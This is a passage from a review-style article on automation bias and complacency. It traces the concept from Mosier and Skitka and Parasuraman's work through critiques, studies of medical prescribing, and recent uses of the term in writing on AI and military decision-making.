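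Still, belief and vigilance are hard to separate, because a pilot who thinks the computer is nearly always right has less reason to scan the instruments. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, two of 44 students who had already seen the aid fail followed its later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure also checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their stated trust in the aid gradually recovered as it kept working, but they continued to check, so the early failure must have done more than lower their opinion of the aid.

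## How human factors researchers received and revised the idea

A year after the chapter appeared, Raja Parasuraman, who had co-edited the book, and Victor Riley of Honeywell placed automation bias in a wider scheme. *Humans and Automation* (1997) described the "use, misuse, disuse, and abuse" of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and disuse is relying on it too little. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a job without due regard for how well people will perform the part that remains.

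Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrated misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Mosier and Skitka would have called that an omission error. To illustrate disuse, Lee and See described paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

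Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which designers often underestimate because they forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and a warning catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights (these numbers are invented). In 1,000 flights, the crew hears about one real alarm and ten false ones. A crew that learns from this experience to ignore the warning will also ignore the real alarm. A designer can prevent some omission errors by making the warning more sensitive, but this adds false alarms, which lead to either commission errors or disuse.

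### Joining bias to complacency

The term "misuse" covered both complacency and automation bias, but researchers went on studying them separately for another decade. Complacency researchers had people supervise an automatic system while doing other tasks by hand, counted the system failures they missed, and explained the misses by where people directed their attention. Automation bias researchers gave people an aid that offered advice, and explained their errors with ideas from the psychology of judgment. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed both sets of experiments and argued that the two phenomena overlap.

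Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the best-known complacency experiment in 1993. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges. The routine sometimes failed to deal with a malfunction, which participants then had to catch themselves. They detected 82% of these failures when the routine's reliability alternated between high and low, and 33% when it stayed constant. The difference disappeared in a further experiment where people only had to monitor, so the gauges were not too hard to read. Participants with several tasks had apparently moved their attention to the ones that seemed to need it.

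This is very close to the omission half of the 80-student experiment, and researchers from either tradition could have run either study.

Parasuraman and Manzey's model starts with how prone a person is to complacency, which depends on the person (their attitude to technology, for example) and on the automation (how reliable and consistent it is). Under a heavy workload, this tendency leads the person to pay less attention to the raw data, either by looking less often or by looking without really taking the data in. If the automation is working, nothing bad happens, and the person learns that less attention was enough. If it fails, the person makes an omission or commission error, and noticing the failure makes them more careful afterwards.

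Most automation works most of the time, so using it teaches people to be careless far more often than it teaches them to be cautious. That would explain why a more reliable aid can leave its users worse at catching its failures. The model also fits a later finding by Manzey and colleagues, who saw students open all the relevant readings and still follow a wrong diagnosis.

The model would fit many other results too. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that errors arise from the interaction of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics, and with so many possible causes it is hard to name a finding that would refute the whole model. Its more specific claim, that attention is central, is easier to test. If that claim is right, freeing people's attention should reduce commission errors as well as omission errors, even when their opinion of the aid stays the same. Parasuraman and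 Manzey wrote that automation bias "also" depends on attention, which leaves room for the older account, in which people see the evidence but give it too little weight.

### Whether training helps

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts as well as novices. Yet Skitka and colleagues, who studied one- and two-person crews, found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

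The two statements are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated", since the specially trained crews still followed some wrong instructions. But a reduction of about a third is useful in a cockpit, and a reader of the 2010 abstract could easily conclude that training does nothing.

Later evidence is mixed. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose job candidates with an AI system's help. On one task, those who had learned that the system made errors clicked on detailed information 22 times on average, compared with 12 times in the control group and 15 among people reminded that the decision was their responsibility. But this first group also spent only about half as long as the control group on the ordinary pages at the same level, so they may not have checked more overall.

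### Is it a bias at all?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a "folk model". In their view, an investigator sees that a crew missed something, calls the crew complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason they missed it. They argued that the label adds nothing to the observation and that no accident could count against it. Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that such concepts are scientific because researchers can measure them separately from the outcome and use them to make predictions.

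The reply is convincing for laboratory work like the 1993 experiment, in which the researchers changed the automation's reliability and predicted where detection would suffer. It is much less convincing for accident reports, where the missed fault is often the only evidence of complacency. Explanations based on automation bias have the same weakness. Saying that a pilot shut down the wrong engine because of automation bias explains very little without other evidence, such as a record of what the pilot looked at.

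Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a more technical objection in 2000, which Moray developed in 2003. They argued that nobody can watch everything at once, so even someone who follows the best possible strategy will miss some failures.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose someone looks at a gauge at random moments, *r* times an hour on average, and each fault stays visible for *w* hours. The chance of missing a fault is then e^(−*rw*). If unhandled faults occur λ times an hour, each miss costs *C* and each look costs *c* (because it takes attention from other work), the total cost per hour is

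*c* × *r* + λ × *C* × e^(−*rw*)

Under the best strategy, a person misses each fault with probability *c*/(λ*Cw*), as long as looking is worthwhile at all. So a sensible person will miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. If that share is 5% when there are ten faults an hour, it is 50% when there is one an hour. In both cases, the person misses one fault every two hours. On these assumptions, a more reliable aid frees people's attention without reducing the number of faults they miss.

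The 1993 result is harder to explain this way, because the automation failed about equally often, on average, under constant and variable reliability. But people whose automation varies in reliability have an extra reason to check it, because they need to find out how well it is working now. The gap between 82% and 33% may be partly sensible behaviour, but no one can tell how much without calculating the best strategy.

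Manzey's team largely answered Moray's criticism with a simulated life-support system, in which they could count the necessary readings that each student skipped. This count doesn't show whether complete checking was worth the effort, but it is a much better measure than missed failures.

The concept can also make people look for only one kind of mistake. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Advice to distrust the computer would not have helped them. Dzindolet and colleagues built their framework around both misuse and disuse for this reason. Such cases make general distrust a poor remedy, but they do not refute automation bias, since the same person can follow bad advice and reject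 good advice.

More than twenty years after the original chapter, Mosier wrote another on the same question with Manzey. "Humans and Automated Decision Aids: A Match Made in Heaven?" is in Mouloua and Hancock's *Human Performance in Automated and Autonomous Systems*, and its title plays on the 1996 chapter's "Made for each other?" Mosier and Skitka had defined automation bias as a shortcut in judgment, while Manzey and Parasuraman had tied it to attention. Mouloua had also co-edited the 1996 book, and the new one opens with a tribute to Parasuraman, Moray and the vigilance researcher Joel Warm.

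### The definition in medicine

Doctors use decision aids that read scans, interpret heart traces and warn about dangerous prescriptions. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) set out to compare research on such aids with the older work. They found 890 papers and kept 40, only six of them from health care. They included only studies in which people could do the task by hand and could verify whether the automation was correct.

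Most human factors researchers thought automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera found it in single tasks too, usually when people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring for one, and when verification was complex. They proposed that mental load matters, whatever its source, so even a doctor with only one task may rely on the aid. But few of the 40 studies they reviewed had reported a significance test against people working without automation, so the evidence for this pattern is uneven.

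Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, kept Mosier and Skitka's definition almost word for word and ran an experiment with the comparison that many of those studies lacked. In a simulated prescribing system, 120 medical students near the end of their degrees worked through nine patient scenarios, each with a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The system gave no alerts in a third of the scenarios and correctly flagged the dangerous medicine in another third. In the rest, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them to double-check the alerts against it.

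| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios analysed | 324 | 338 | 356 |
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. These percentages come from raw totals that seem to cover different numbers of scenarios, because Lyell and colleagues excluded some in which a planned interruption never happened. Per scenario, the cut is about 60% and the rise about 70%. The totals also include slips, such as copying a dose wrongly, that incorrect alerts did not make more common.

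The commission result improves on the 80-student experiment, which had no baseline for wrong instructions. Here, the baseline is how often students with no alerts withheld the safe medicine. The experiment still cannot show that it mattered that the alerts were automated, since wrong advice from a pharmacist might have had the same effect.

Based on the per-scenario figures, the alerts could be wrong in about 46% of scenarios before the medical students would do just as well without them, assuming every error counts equally and people behave the same at any failure rate. The equivalent figure for the 80-student experiment was about 20%. Working alone, those 80 students caught almost all the events the aid left unreported, while the medical students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions, so even a poor aid can help a lot when people do poorly without it.

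Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated scenarios affected the errors. These results seem to conflict with Lyell and Coiera's idea about mental load, but the complicated scenarios may not have been much harder, since students without alerts missed dangerous medicines about equally often in simple and complicated ones. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi later found that decision support reduced the share of time people spent viewing information that could verify a prescription. When the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors, as the attention model would predict.

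Students did not always trust the alerts, either. In 8.3% of scenarios, they overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine, often explaining that the patient needed treatment for the condition or usually took the drug.

### Current uses of the term

As the term spread, its definition loosened. A much-cited 2012 medical review by Kate Goddard and colleagues called automation bias a tendency to over-rely on automation, and many writers on artificial intelligence now use it in that sense. Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) reviewed 35 studies and defined it as a tendency "to over-rely on automated recommendations". That wording leaves out cases where the aid gives no alert, and therefore the omission errors that Mosier and Skitka had treated as half of the problem. In policy work, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's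 research centre CSET, likewise applies the term to excessive reliance on AI systems in general.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, discuss automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. They use the term to mean trusting AI outputs without enough scrutiny. This definition keeps the idea of missing verification but drops the mental shortcut and the two kinds of error. The looser meaning suits a report on general-purpose AI, which people use for much more than monitoring and advice, but it also makes the bias harder to measure because someone has to decide how much scrutiny is enough.

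Kahn and colleagues cite both Goddard's definition and the 1996 wording. They compared 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers counted a change to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, but only in easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft.

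By that measure, cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%, including rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The experiment could measure only commission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets' military training may explain their lower rate, but they also took the survey three years after the public did and scored higher in practice (77% correct against 52%). The adjusted estimates do account for practice scores.

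The label on the advice made little difference. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases after advice from an AI and in 6.1% after advice from a human. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Some of what the researchers counted as automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make disuse far more common than misuse. That figure is probably misleading because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a person's correct first answer. Those people had nothing to change, but the scoring would count them as rejecting good advice. The analysis of the public covers 1,592 rounds, close to the total of about 1,580 for all easy rounds with AI advice (702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 45% of those rounds).

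*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when a state-of-the-art language model was wrong. The article defines automation bias as over-trust and keeps the distinction between omission and commission errors, but limits commission errors to cases where a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contradictory information. Mosier and Skitka's definition would also include a physician who accepted the model's wrong diagnosis without checking anything.
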